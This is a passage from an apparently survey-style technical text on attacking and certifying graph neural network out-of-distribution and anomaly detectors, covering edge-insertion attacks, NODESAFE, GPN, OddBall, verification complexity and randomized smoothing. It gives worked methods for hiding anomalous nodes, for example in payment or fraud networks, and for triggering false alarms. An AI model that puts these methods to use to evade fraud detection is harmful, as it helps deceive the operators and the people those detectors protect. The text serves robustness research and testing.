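| 2 | −6.00 | −4.00 | Flagged |
| 3 | −6.86 | −4.43 | Flagged |
| 4 | −7.50 | −4.75 | Flagged |
| 5 | −8.00 | −5.00 | Accepted |

Each new edge has less effect than the last because the average covers more neighbours. For the same reason, nodes with many neighbours are harder to hide. If the target had 40 neighbours at $-3$ instead of four, the attacker would need 46 new edges. A local limit of 50% more edges would prevent the attack in both cases, since the attacker could add only two edges to the node with four neighbours and 20 to the node with 40.

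False-alarm attacks work the same way. An ID node with an energy of $-7$ and four neighbours at $-6$ scores $-6.5$, so the detector accepts it. Eight new edges to nodes with energies of $-1$ would raise its score to $-4.83$ and trigger an alarm. In a payment network, an attacker might add these edges by opening eight odd-looking accounts and sending money from each to the victim, without access to the victim's account.

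These examples hold every node's initial energy fixed. In a real GNN, a new edge also changes the features that the network combines, so the initial energies change before GNNSafe averages them. Links to typical ID nodes would probably lower the target's initial energy, so the attack would need fewer edges. But the target's unusual features would also reach its new neighbours and could raise their energies, in which case the attack would need more. An attack on a real graph could therefore require fewer or more than five edges.

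### NODESAFE and extreme scores

One neighbour with extreme energy can be enough to fool the detector. In the example, adding one edge to a node with an energy of $-27$ lowers the neighbours' average to $-7.8$ and the target's score to $-4.9$, which the detector accepts.

*Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* identifies this weakness in GNNSafe without considering an attacker. Energies have no upper or lower limit, and ordinary classification training does little to prevent extreme ones, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the class probabilities. Averaging then spreads the extreme energies to neighbouring nodes.

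The paper's method, NODESAFE, adds two penalties during training, one on variation between nodes in the length of the logit vector and one on variation in the sum of the logits. The table gives FPR95 with and without these penalties on three citation networks, with no attack.

| How the researchers made the OOD nodes | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the graph's structure | 73.2% → 25.6% | 74.7% → 57.9% | 44.6% → 23.8% |
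| Mixing node features | 38.9% → 23.1% | 68.8% → 42.5% | 33.9% → 22.0% |
| Holding out some classes | 30.8% → 29.4% | 36.5% → 29.3% | 36.5% → 25.0% |

NODESAFE should make attacks through a single extreme neighbour harder, but it does not rule them out. Its penalties only encourage similar logits on the training data, so a new or attacked node can still have an extreme energy.

The paper's lower bound on the energy is also wrong. For $C$ classes and a logit vector of length $M$, the paper puts the energy between $-\log C-M/\sqrt C$ and $-\log C+M/\sqrt C$. With seven classes and the logits $(10,0,0,0,0,0,0)$, the length is 10 and the stated minimum is $-5.7$, but the actual energy is $-10.0$. A correct lower bound is $-\log C-M$, or $-11.9$ here. The error matters for miss attacks because a confidently classified neighbour can look more familiar than the paper's bound allows.

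### How Graph Posterior Network uses neighbours

*Graph Posterior Network* (Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) combines evidence from neighbours differently. Its model, GPN, first uses the features of each node $u$ alone to estimate how densely the training data of each class $c$ cover that part of the feature space. It turns this density into a pseudo-count $\beta_c(u)$, which acts like the number of similar training examples. An unfamiliar node receives counts close to zero.

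GPN then adds up the counts of all nodes, weighted by their closeness to the node it is scoring:

$$\beta^{\mathrm{agg}}_c(v)=\sum_u\Pi_{vu}\,\beta_c(u)$$

The weights $\Pi_{vu}$ come from personalised PageRank. A random walker starts at $v$, follows edges and occasionally jumps back to $v$, and $\Pi_{vu}$ is the share of time the walker spends at $u$. The weights for each node add up to 1. With the usual prior count of one for each of the $C$ classes, the OOD score is minus the total evidence:

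$$S_{\mathrm{GPN}}(v)=-\Big(C+\sum_{c=1}^{C}\beta^{\mathrm{agg}}_c(v)\Big)$$

Stadler and colleagues designed GPN to satisfy three axioms about uncertainty. One is that a node with familiar features should make predictions for its neighbours more certain. This is reasonable when similar nodes tend to connect, but a miss attack exploits it. Suppose new edges shift 10% of an OOD node's weight from nodes with almost no evidence to ID nodes that each have a total count of 1,000. The OOD node gains about 100 pseudo-examples, although its own features are still unfamiliar.

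One advantage of GPN over GNNSafe in this situation is that its initial counts depend only on each node's own features, so changing edges cannot alter them. An operator can compare a node's counts before and after the spreading step and review nodes whose counts come almost entirely from their neighbours. The attacker cannot remove that difference by adding edges, because a successful attack creates it. However, ordinary ID nodes with incomplete or noisy features can show the same difference, and helping such nodes is a main reason to use neighbours.

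GPN's uncertainty estimates may have other weaknesses. GPN represents uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible class probabilities. Dang and colleagues cite earlier work on non-graph models of this kind, in which attackers made the uncertainty estimates unreliable by altering the inputs.

### Poor detection before any attack

An attack study needs a detector that works on unaltered data, and the 2026 revision of the survey by Cai and colleagues shows that this cannot be assumed. They tested eight detectors, including GNNSafe, NODESAFE and GPN, on artificial graphs with 1,200 nodes, three classes and about 12 edges per node. Half of the test nodes were OOD. They generated ten datasets for each of three kinds of graph: those whose nodes linked mostly to their own class, those whose nodes linked mostly to other classes, and those whose nodes linked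 without regard to class.

The first two tests each changed one property of the OOD nodes. The feature shift altered how some features vary together but left the information about the class intact. The structural shift rewired edges but preserved each node's features, its number of edges, and the number of edges between each pair of classes. A third test combined the two shifts, and in a fourth the OOD nodes belonged to new classes.

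| Change | AUROC across detectors and graphs |
|---|---|
| Features, structure or both | 48.9% to 51.5% |
| New classes | 45.1% to 63.6% |

Under the first three changes, every detector performed about as well as random guessing. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID nodes, the detectors also accepted about 94% to 96% of OOD nodes. An attacker whose node differed from the ID data only in these ways would not need to alter anything to get past them.

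Because these shifts are deliberately subtle, the results do not show that graph detectors always fail. On Cora, for example, NODESAFE detected about three quarters of the OOD nodes with an altered structure. But the results do show that a detector can respond to edges in general and still miss a particular change in them.

Averaging over neighbours did not always help. On a task with new classes and edges that connected nodes regardless of class, averaging energy over neighbours, as GNNSafe does, lowered AUROC from 59.9% to 57.5%. A simpler score, based on a few normal distributions fitted to the raw node features, reached 79.5% on the same task. Because this score doesn't use edges, changing them cannot affect it, but it was also close to chance on the structural shift.

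### Attacks on a graph model's confidence

Cai and colleagues review 63 graph OOD detection methods but do not list adversarial attacks among future research directions. Dang and colleagues come closest to filling this gap, because they attack softmax confidence, which is an OOD score with the sign reversed. Their underconfidence attack lowers the confidence, and their overconfidence attack raises it. Both keep the predicted label the same, so the tampering can't be detected from the model's accuracy.

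The underconfidence attack moves the class probabilities towards a uniform distribution. At each step, it uses the gradient to rate the edges that touch the target and gives less weight to those likely to change the label. It keeps several promising versions of the graph, since the best first edge may not belong to the best set of edges. If an edit changes the label, the attack tries to restore the original label in the next step.

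In 100 attempts, this attack lowered confidence by an average of 0.36 and kept the label every time. A simpler gradient attack lowered it by 0.29 and succeeded 76 times. Flipping random edges at the target lowered it by 0.24, about two thirds as much as the best attack, whereas random noise on an image usually has a far smaller effect than an attack of the same size. Ordinary errors in a graph's edge data could therefore cause many false alarms without any attacker.

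Most of the study's results use the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. With temperature scaling, a standard correction for confidence, the overconfidence attack raised this error on Cora from 0.045 to 0.070. With another correction, DCGC, the same attack lowered the error from 0.047 to 0.041, probably because the model had been underconfident in its correct predictions.

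Calibration error is a poor guide to how well a detector resists attack. Computing it requires a correct label, which an OOD node does not have, and it does not measure how many nodes cross a threshold. Dang and colleagues also attacked only nodes from the known classes. A miss attack on an OOD node should be easier in one respect, because the attacker does not need to preserve the label.

### Searching for edges without gradients

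EvA, an attack by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm instead of gradients. It begins with many random lists of edges to flip and measures how much damage each list does. It then combines parts of the best lists, replaces some edges at random and repeats. To avoid wasting the budget, it considers only edges with at least one end at an attacked node.

On the citation network CoraML, flipping 1% of the edges at the attacked nodes reduced classification accuracy to 74.8%, and flipping 5% reduced it to 53.0%. At about 5%, many of the models tested were less accurate than a network that ignored the edges. On average across the experiments, the EvA attack lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points more than the best earlier attack.

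EvA was also used to attack single nodes, changing at most ten edges for each. It failed on two CoraML nodes, while PRBCD, the leading gradient attack, failed on 16. PRBCD was better when the attacker could change only one edge, and EvA was better with two or more. This fits the explanation that gradients miss the combined effect of changing several edges. A graph detector that has withstood only gradient attacks could therefore still be easy to fool.

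The method would transfer readily to OOD detection because it needs only the model's outputs. An attacker could rank the lists of edges by the detector's final score, after all the averaging. Knowing only whether one node was accepted or flagged would not be enough, since every failed list would look equally bad. The main obstacle is that the method needs many queries, which a deployed service could limit.

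### Hiding anomalies in a graph

Graph anomaly detection is the task of finding nodes with unusual features or connections. It is the same as OOD detection if the normal nodes are the in-distribution data. Zhu and colleagues attacked OddBall, an anomaly detector that doesn't use a neural network.

For each node, OddBall counts the nodes $N$ and the edges $E$ in the graph formed by the node and its immediate neighbours. In most real networks, $\log E$ rises roughly linearly with $\log N$. OddBall fits a line to this relationship across all the nodes and gives a high score to any node far from it. A node falls below the line if its neighbours have almost no links among themselves, and above it if nearly all of them are linked to each other.

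An attacker can hide a node of the first kind by adding edges between its neighbours, without changing any of the node's own edges. OddBall fits its line to the altered graph, so every edit can also move the line. This makes it a poisoning attack, and the attacker has to account for both effects.

Zhu and colleagues tested graphs with about 1,000 nodes and chose 10 or 30 targets from the 50 most anomalous nodes. The attack reduced the targets' total anomaly score by up to 90%. On the three real networks, it changed about four, five and nine edges per target. Adding edges lowered one node's score from 6.05 to 0.69, and deleting edges lowered another's from 8.4 to 0.29. Fitting the line with a method less sensitive to outliers reduced the damage only slightly.

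They also report that the same altered graphs worked well against two other anomaly detectors, one of them based on a GNN. But in these experiments they labelled nodes as anomalous if OddBall gave them high scores, which may have made the transfer easier.

With 30 targets and the largest budget, a statistical test found a difference between the edge counts before and after the attack on two of the three real networks, with p-values of about 0.01 to 0.04. A defender would need a trusted copy of the original graph to run this test. The main results are reductions in score, so they do not measure the share of targets that would have passed a fixed threshold.

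### Fraud and intrusion detectors

Recent work on fraud concerns classifiers trained on labelled examples of fraud, not detectors that recognise unfamiliar behaviour. The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) describes two attacks on such classifiers. One uses a substitute model to prepare changes to account attributes. The other injects new accounts into a social network to hide chosen fake accounts, and needs no access to the classifier's internals. An attacker who can open accounts could try the injection attack against a graph OOD detector.

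*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tests a GNN that classifies computer-network traffic. In some of its attacks, compromised machines open harmless or malicious connections to random targets. Other attacks add as many as 1,000 nodes, and these affected the detector only when they added more than 100. Adversarial training slowed the fall in the detection rate for several kinds of malicious traffic.

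Where injected nodes connect matters more than how many there are, so the result for added nodes does not necessarily mean that graph detectors can tolerate many of them. In the GNNSafe example, five well-chosen edges were enough to hide one node, while a hundred new nodes elsewhere in the graph might not affect that node at all.

### Detecting the attacker's edges

Edges are discrete, so a defender who recognises an attacker's edge can delete it. Li and colleagues' method, GOOD-AT, uses OOD detection to find these edges. It attacks a clean graph with PGD several times, then treats the edges these attacks add as OOD and the original edges as ID. For each attacked graph, it trains a small network to tell the two apart using the features and representations of the nodes at both ends of an edge. Before classifying any nodes, it deletes every edge that at least one of these networks flags.

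The first of the two adaptive attacks tested discards any edge the detectors would flag and picks another. The second adds a penalty for suspicious edges to the attack's objective. The table gives classification accuracy on Cora.

| Budget as a share of edges | No defence | GOOD-AT, ordinary attack | GOOD-AT, discarding attack | GOOD-AT, penalty attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78.3% | 84.3% | 82.6% | 82.9% |
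| 9% | 72.2% | 82.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| 15% | 66.4% | 81.6% | 76.5% | 78.6% |

At the largest budget, GOOD-AT raised accuracy by about 15 points, and the stronger adaptive attack removed a third of that gain. Li and colleagues hypothesize, but do not prove, that the most harmful edges are also the most unusual, so attackers who choose normal-looking edges do less damage.

Both adaptive attacks are variants of PGD, so a search like EvA's, restricted to edges that the detectors accept, might find more harmful combinations. The trade-off may also be weaker for OOD detection. An attacker who wants to change a paper's label has to link it to papers on other subjects, which often looks odd. An attacker who wants to hide an OOD node can link it to any familiar nodes, and so can choose the links that look most natural.

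*Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) found a similar trade-off for graph foundation models, which learn from many graphs so that developers can apply them to new ones. It tested whether a monitor can recognise attacked inputs from the model's internal representations. One attack imitated the typical representations of a chosen class. In one setting it changed 66% of predictions and evaded a detector that compared inputs with individual classes. It also reduced the AUROC of two more specialised tests to 60% and 54%. No attack both fooled the model and evaded a third kind of test, which compared each input with the clean data as a whole and flagged unusually high or low density.

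That third test resembles an OOD detector, so the result is encouraging. However, the monitor had to detect tampering strong enough to change a prediction. An attacker may need a much smaller change to get an OOD node accepted, because the model already assigns it to a known class.

### How to test a graph OOD detector

A direct test could start with a simple attack. The tester fixes the threshold on clean ID nodes, picks OOD nodes that the detector catches, and links each one to the ID nodes with the lowest scores. After every edit, the tester must rerun the whole detector, including message passing, because the initial scores change too. A search like EvA's can then look for smaller sets of edges, starting from those the simple attack found.

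The most useful result is the number of edits needed to hide each node, reported separately for nodes with few and many neighbours. An average over all nodes would conceal how much easier it is to hide a node with two edges than one with 50. The tester should also repeat the attack to cause false alarms, and should count changed decisions at both ends of every new edge.

A score that uses only node features is also a useful baseline, since edge changes cannot affect it. If the graph detector performs worse than this baseline after two or three edge changes per node, using neighbours hurts detection against such an attacker. If a search finds no successful attack that changes four edges, changing a different four might still succeed, and only a certificate can rule that out.

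## What can be proved about graph classifiers

Most certificates for graph models guarantee that a node or a whole graph keeps its predicted label under any change within the budget, so they cover classifiers, not OOD scores. Researchers obtain them by searching all permitted graphs, bounding the worst case, or taking a vote of the model's predictions on many altered copies of the graph.

### Questions that no algorithm can answer

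Exact verification aims for a definite yes or no answer. In *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) studied a general version of this problem called output reachability. Given a GNN and descriptions of the permitted inputs and an unwanted output, the task is to decide whether any permitted input produces that output. For example, a chemist might ask whether a model could ever label a molecule containing a certain toxic group as safe.

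For graph-level models, they proved that no algorithm can always answer this correctly if the graphs can be of any size, the nodes can have enough neighbours and the features are expressive enough. The proof relies on Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle that no algorithm can solve in general. Each tile has one word on top and one below, and the goal is to find a sequence of tiles that spells the same text in both rows. With the tiles aab/aa, b/abb and ba/bb, the order 1, 3, 1, 2 spells aabbaaabb in both rows.

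Sälzer and Lange show how to turn any set of tiles into a GNN that outputs 0 only for graphs that encode a solution to the tiling puzzle. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a GNN can output 0 could therefore tell whether any set of tiles has a solution, which no algorithm can do. Robustness over an unlimited set of graphs can't be decided in general either, because a model is robust exactly when no permitted input produces a wrong output.

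Node-level models are easier to verify. If each node has a limited number of neighbours, an algorithm can decide output reachability. A tree of depth $k$ can represent everything that reaches a node through $k$ layers of message passing, and the algorithm goes through every possible tree shape. For each shape, the GNN becomes an ordinary ReLU network whose inputs are the node features, and existing methods can verify it.

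This proves that verification is possible, but the method is far too slow to use. With up to ten neighbours per node and three layers, the largest tree has $1+10+90+810=911$ nodes, and the algorithm may also have to check all the smaller trees. The result also fails if the permitted inputs must contain a node connected to every other node, because that node gives the model access to information from the whole graph.

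### How hard the solvable cases are

Later work identifies which kinds of GNN an algorithm can verify. *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (Sälzer, 2026) summarises much of this work and settles the case where each node has a limited number of neighbours, using a proof idea from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Two other papers study quantized models, which store every number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) covers models that only pass messages between neighbours. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer et al., 2025) covers models that also have a readout, which combines information from all the nodes in the graph.

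The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a model accepts any permitted input. A truncated ReLU keeps each value between 0 and 1.

| Model | Permitted inputs | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-level, ReLU | Graphs of any size, real-valued features | No algorithm exists |
| Node-level, ReLU | Any number of neighbours, finitely many feature values | No algorithm exists |
| Node-level, truncated ReLU | Any number of neighbours, finitely many feature values | PSPACE-complete |
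| Node-level, truncated ReLU | Limited number of neighbours, any rational features | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Quantized, no readout | Any graph | PSPACE-complete |
| Quantized, with readout | Any graph | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Quantized, with readout | Limited number of nodes | NP-complete |

All known methods for PSPACE-complete and NP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. NEXPTIME-complete problems are at least as hard and provably have no polynomial-time method. Sälzer's result holds even when each node has at most three neighbours.

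The strict impossibility results do not apply to deployed models, because these use finite precision. But general verification still takes a lot of computation at finite precision, as the rows for quantized models show.

### Why a fixed budget is easier but still expensive

A robustness certificate usually starts from one known graph and allows a limited number of edge changes. This leaves finitely many graphs, so an algorithm could in principle check them all. Sälzer and Lange point out that their impossibility result therefore does not conflict with earlier certificates of this kind.

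Checking every graph is still impractical. The Cora citation network has 2,708 nodes and therefore 3,665,278 possible undirected edges. An attacker who changes three of them can produce

$$\binom{3{,}665{,}278}{3}\approx8\times10^{18}$$

different graphs. A computer that checked a billion graphs per second would need about 260 years.

Finding a successful attack within a budget is NP-complete even for a fixed GNN, as Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) show in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*. Their tool, Roblight, avoids checking most of the graphs:

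1. It marks every edge that the attacker may change as unknown.
2. It runs the GNN on the graph closest to the original that agrees with the choices made so far. If the label changes, the search has found an attack.
3. Otherwise, it computes lower and upper bounds on every node's features, layer by layer, allowing each unknown edge to be present or absent. If the bounds show that the label cannot change, it drops this branch of the search.
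4. If neither test settles the matter, it picks an unknown edge, preferably close to the target node. It then continues once with the edge present and once with it absent.

Taking the attacker's budget into account can make the bounds tighter. Suppose a GNN adds up the features of a node's five neighbours, which are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the attacker can delete two edges. If the budget is ignored, the lower bound on the sum is 0, because all five neighbours could disappear. Including the budget raises it to 6, the sum of the three smallest values. In Lu and colleagues' tests, however, this refinement hardly changed the running time. Reusing earlier calculations and choosing edges near the target helped much more.

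Roblight, an exact verification tool, was tested on networks with four layers, while earlier exact tools had struggled beyond three. On Cora, the task was to verify each node at budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 deleted edges, using a GNN that adds up the features of each node's neighbours. Roblight solved 10,826 of the 10,832 cases within the five-minute limit, averaging 0.22 seconds. GNNev, an earlier tool that relies on a general-purpose solver, solved 8,122 and averaged 23 seconds.

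Roblight can also find the largest number of edge deletions that a node withstands. Of Cora's 2,708 nodes, 1,447 kept their label no matter how many edges the attacker deleted, while the labels of 580 could change after a single deletion. It failed to finish within ten minutes on only 17 nodes.

These results are exact, but they cover only deletions. Lu and colleagues treat Cora's edges as directed, so each node has only two incoming edges on average, and an attacker has few nearby edges to delete. An attacker who can also add edges could link any of the other 2,707 nodes to the target. An attacker who wants to hide an OOD node would usually add edges. Roblight can handle additions too, but Lu and colleagues tested them only on small graphs, averaging 18 nodes in one dataset and 33 in the other. Exact verification is therefore more promising for single molecules than for a large social network.

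*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) extends NNV, a verification framework that already handled many kinds of neural network, to graph layers.

### Bounds for feature changes

Bounding the worst case is faster than computing it exactly. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced the first certificate of this kind for GNNs. It covers graph convolutional networks (GCNs), which take a weighted average over each node's neighbours, and it holds against attackers who can change node features but not edges.

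The features are binary, such as whether a word appears in a paper. The attacker can flip at most $Q$ of them in total, and at most $q$ at any one node. The flips can be at the target node or at any node whose features reach it. For a target node with label $y^*$, the certificate needs a lower bound on the worst-case margin over every other class $y$:

$$m(y^*,y)=\min_{\text{permitted flips}}\big(f_{y^*}-f_y\big)$$

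If this margin is positive for every other class, no permitted change can alter the label.

The minimum is hard to compute because the features are discrete and the ReLU function has a bend at zero. Zügner and Günnemann relax both. They let each feature take any value between 0 and 1, and they replace the ReLU with a set of linear limits. If a neuron's input $t$ always lies between $R<0$ and $S>0$, its output $h$ only has to satisfy

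$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge t,\qquad h\le\frac{S(t-R)}{S-R}$$

For example, with $R=-1$, $S=3$ and $t=0$, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to 0.75. The extra freedom can only lower the minimum, so a positive minimum still proves that the label is safe.

The relaxed problem is a linear program, meaning its objective and constraints are linear. Allowing fractional features does not change the optimal value, because the linear program always has an optimal solution in which every feature is 0 or 1. To save time, Zügner and Günnemann work with the dual problem, where any valid solution gives a lower bound on the margin, so they do not have to find the best one.

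They used the same bound during training, penalizing nodes whose guaranteed margin was too small. The table shows the share of nodes certified for $Q=12$ and the accuracy on nodes whose labels were not used in training.

| Dataset | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, robust training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 83% | 83% |
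| Citeseer | 17% | 76% | 67% | 68% |
| PubMed | 15% | 63% | 86% | 86% |

Robust training greatly increased the number of certified nodes with almost no effect on accuracy, a much better trade-off than image detectors usually achieve. However, the certificates cover only small attacks. On Cora-ML, where each node has 2,879 features, the attacker can flip only 12 features across the whole neighbourhood.

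### Polyhedral bounds

Interval bounds, introduced in the section on image certificates, do not track how neurons' values depend on each other. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation with Polyhedra Abstract Interpretation* (Chen, Marussy and colleagues, 2024) tracks these dependencies by bounding each value with linear expressions of the original features. "Node perturbation" means changing node features, and the edges again stay fixed.

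They illustrate the benefit with a two-node graph. After one feature flip, the score of class 0 lies between 1 and 2, and the score of class 1 lies between 1.5 and 3. Interval bounds allow the scores 2 and 1.5 to occur together, so they cannot prove that class 1 always wins. But both scores contain a shared term, which cancels when we subtract them:

$$o_1-o_0=\tfrac12(u+v)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are one feature of each node, and both equal 1 in the original graph. A single flip can lower the difference from 1 to 0.5, so the classifier still predicts class 1.

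The next table shows the share of nodes that each method certified against 10 feature flips, using the same trained networks.

| Method | Citeseer | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 2.1% | 13.7% | 2.2% |
| Zügner and Günnemann's bound | 21.4% | 55.0% | 12.9% |
| Polyhedral bounds | 21.6% | 55.2% | 13.6% |

Both tighter methods are far better than intervals, but the polyhedral bounds certify only slightly more nodes than the 2019 method. The two do not certify exactly the same nodes, so a developer can run both and accept a certificate from either.

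The effect of edge changes is harder to bound in this way. Each layer combines its inputs using weights that depend on the edges, so an attacker who can change edges also changes those weights. In a GCN, adding one edge to a node changes the weights of its other edges too. Bounds for edge changes exist, but only for particular models. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem because it uses only the model's outputs.

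### Smoothing a graph by flipping edges

Smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the pixels of an image. For a graph, it makes many noisy copies by randomly flipping entries of the adjacency matrix, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The certificate follows from comparing the noisy copies of the clean graph with those of the attacked graph.

Suppose each entry flips with probability 0.1, and the attacker changes one entry by adding or deleting an edge. All the other entries have the same distribution in the copies of the clean graph and the copies of the attacked graph. The changed entry has its clean value in 90% of the copies of the clean graph and 10% of the copies of the attacked graph.

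Let $p$ be the share of clean copies that vote for the winning label. In the worst case for the defender, as many of these votes as possible come from copies where the entry has its clean value, because the attack makes those copies nine times rarer. They can account for at most 0.9 of the total. The rest of the votes come from copies that the attack makes nine times more common. For $p\ge0.9$, the share of votes after the attack is therefore at least

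$$p'\ge0.1+9(p-0.9)$$

The label is safe when the clean vote is above about 0.944, the point at which the vote can fall to $p'=0.5$. For example, a clean vote of 0.99 stays at 0.91 or more, but a clean vote of 0.94 can fall to 0.46 and lose its majority.

When an attack changes two entries, a noisy copy can agree with the clean graph at both, one or neither of them. These cases have probabilities 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01 in copies of the clean graph, and 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81 in copies of the attacked graph. Assigning the winning votes to the cases in the same way gives the following limits.

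| Clean vote | Vote after one change, at least | Vote after two changes, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 0.995 | 0.955 | 0.595 |

A vote of 0.99 is thus enough for one change, but two changes require about 0.994. More noise would lower these requirements. If entries flipped with probability 0.3, a vote of 0.79 would be enough for one change and 0.91 for two, but the model would have to classify much noisier graphs.

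The proof works for any GNN and for graph-level models. However, it applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, as Chen, Marussy and colleagues point out. As with images, sampling leaves a small chance of error. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, used a million noisy copies in their graph experiments and allowed an error probability of 1%.

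### Sparse graphs need two kinds of noise

Flipping every entry of the adjacency matrix with the same probability ruins a typical graph because it has far more missing edges than real ones. On Cora, a flip probability of 0.1 would delete about 540 of the 5,429 real edges and add about 366,000 false ones. The real edges would then make up little more than 1% of the noisy graph. Lowering the probability does not help enough. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that flipping 1% of the entries on Cora-ML would add about 28 random edges per node, while the average node has six real ones.

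Their solution, sparsity-aware smoothing, deletes each existing edge with probability $p_-$ and adds each missing edge with probability $p_+$. In one experiment they used $p_-=0.4$ and $p_+=0.00002$, which on Cora would delete about 2,170 edges and add only about 73.

The proof again groups noisy graphs by how many of the entries the attacker changed agree with the clean graph. If the attacker adds $r_a$ edges and deletes $r_d$, there are only $r_a+r_d+1$ groups, however large the graph is. An earlier certificate for discrete data needed up to about $n^4$ groups for a graph with $n$ nodes, which made it impractical even for small graphs.

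The method also works for binary features, which have the same problem with sparsity. The table compares noise settings for a GCN when the attacker changes features. For each setting, it gives the largest number of changes that can be certified, averaged over the nodes.

| Noise | Added features | Deleted features |
|---|---|---|
| Same probability for all entries, 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| $p_+=0.01$, $p_-=0.6$ | 3.38 | 9.99 |
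| $p_+=0.01$, $p_-=0.8$ | 4.94 | 12.65 |

### Why added edges are the hardest to certify

Bojchevski and colleagues found that certificates against added edges were the hardest to obtain. To see why, suppose the noise only deletes edges, so $p_+=0$.

If the attacker adds $r_a$ edges, the noise deletes all of them with probability $p_-^{r_a}$. The remaining graph then looks just like a noisy copy of the clean graph and gives the winning label a vote of $p$. In the worst case, every other copy votes against that label, so

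$$p'\ge p\,p_-^{r_a}$$

If the attacker instead deletes $r_d$ edges, the noise could have deleted the same edges from the clean graph, which happens with probability $p_-^{r_d}$. In the worst case, all the votes against the winning label come from those copies, which gives

$$p'\ge1-\frac{1-p}{p_-^{r_d}}$$

The table applies these formulas to a clean vote of 0.99. The last column is calculated for a node with four edges, about the average for Cora.

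| Deletion probability $p_-$ | Certified additions | Certified deletions | Edges left per node, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 7 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 17 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 37 | 0.4 |

Certifying robustness to even six added edges requires noise that removes 90% of the edges. The guarantee then comes largely from ignoring the graph, so edge certificates also need a comparison with a baseline that uses only node features.

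Certificates against edge deletions can still be useful when the attacker adds edges. Deleting the false edges from an attacked graph would recover the clean graph, so a certificate that covers at least that many deletions proves that the model predicts the same label on both graphs. This helps after an attack, but it does not guarantee in advance that the predicted label of a clean node will stay the same if edges are added.

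Bojchevski and colleagues also found that robustness varies between GNNs. Of the three models they tested, GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, was the most robust to feature changes. APPNP, which spreads predictions through the graph with personalised PageRank, was the most robust to edge changes. But they concluded that none was really robust, especially to edge changes.

### Certificates for other kinds of attack

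The certificates above treat each node separately, as if the attacker could change the graph differently for each target. In practice, all the nodes share one graph, so the attacker has to choose a single set of changes. A collective certificate gives a lower bound on how many nodes keep their predicted labels under that constraint.

A collective certificate limits how many nodes' labels an attacker can change with a single budget. Suppose a graph has 100 nodes, each node can withstand two changes that affect it, and no change affects more than one node. If the attacker can make nine changes, no node has an individual certificate at that budget. But altering a label takes at least three changes, so the attacker can alter at most three labels, and at least 97 nodes keep theirs. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues introduced collective certificates for GNNs in 2021. Chen, Marussy and colleagues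 show how to build one from their polyhedral bounds.

A collective certificate is useful to someone who cares about overall accuracy, but less useful to someone worried about a particular fraudulent account, because it does not identify which three nodes' predictions might change.

Message-interception smoothing, which Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues proposed in 2022, protects against an attacker who controls all the features of a few nodes. It makes randomized copies of the graph, deleting some edges and blanking out all the features of some nodes, so a controlled node can affect the target only in copies where its message gets through. Suppose the node's only path to the target is a single edge, and the noise deletes that edge half the time and independently blanks the node half the time. The message then arrives in a quarter of the copies, so the attacker can change at most a quarter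 of the votes. A class that gets 0.80 of the votes on the clean graph keeps at least 0.55, whatever features the attacker chooses.

Hierarchical smoothing, a 2023 method from the same research group, selects a random subset of nodes and adds noise to the features of those nodes only. This suits defense against an attacker who can change only a few nodes, because most of the graph stays intact in each noisy copy. The certificate depends on how likely the selection is to include the attacked nodes and on how well the noise hides the changes to them.

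### AGNNCert: voting over separate parts of the graph

AGNNCert (Li and Wang, 2025) replaces random noise with a fixed division of the graph. Its guarantee has no sampling error and covers any combination of changes to edges, nodes and features. The method works for both node and graph classification.

In the edge-based version, AGNNCert uses a hash function to assign each edge to one of $T$ groups. An edge's group depends only on that edge, so changing one edge cannot move the others to different groups. AGNNCert then builds $T$ subgraphs, each with all the nodes but only one group of edges. A GNN classifies every subgraph, and AGNNCert outputs the most common label.

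Adding or deleting one edge affects only one subgraph and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $n_A$ votes and the runner-up $n_B$, the label is safe as long as the number of affected subgraphs $m$ satisfies

$$2m<n_A-n_B$$

With 30 subgraphs and a vote of 22 to 5, the gap is 17 votes, so the label stays the same whichever eight edges the attacker changes.

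The edge-based version is weaker against changes to whole nodes, because a node's edges can be spread over many subgraphs. The node-based version solves this by treating each edge as two directed messages and putting all the messages a node sends in the same subgraph. A controlled node can then influence other nodes in only one subgraph, even if the attacker rewrites all its features. The same holds for an injected node, however many edges it has. In the example, the certificate would cover eight controlled or injected nodes. But an edge between existing nodes carries messages in both directions and can affect two subgraphs, so the certificate would cover only four changes to such edges.

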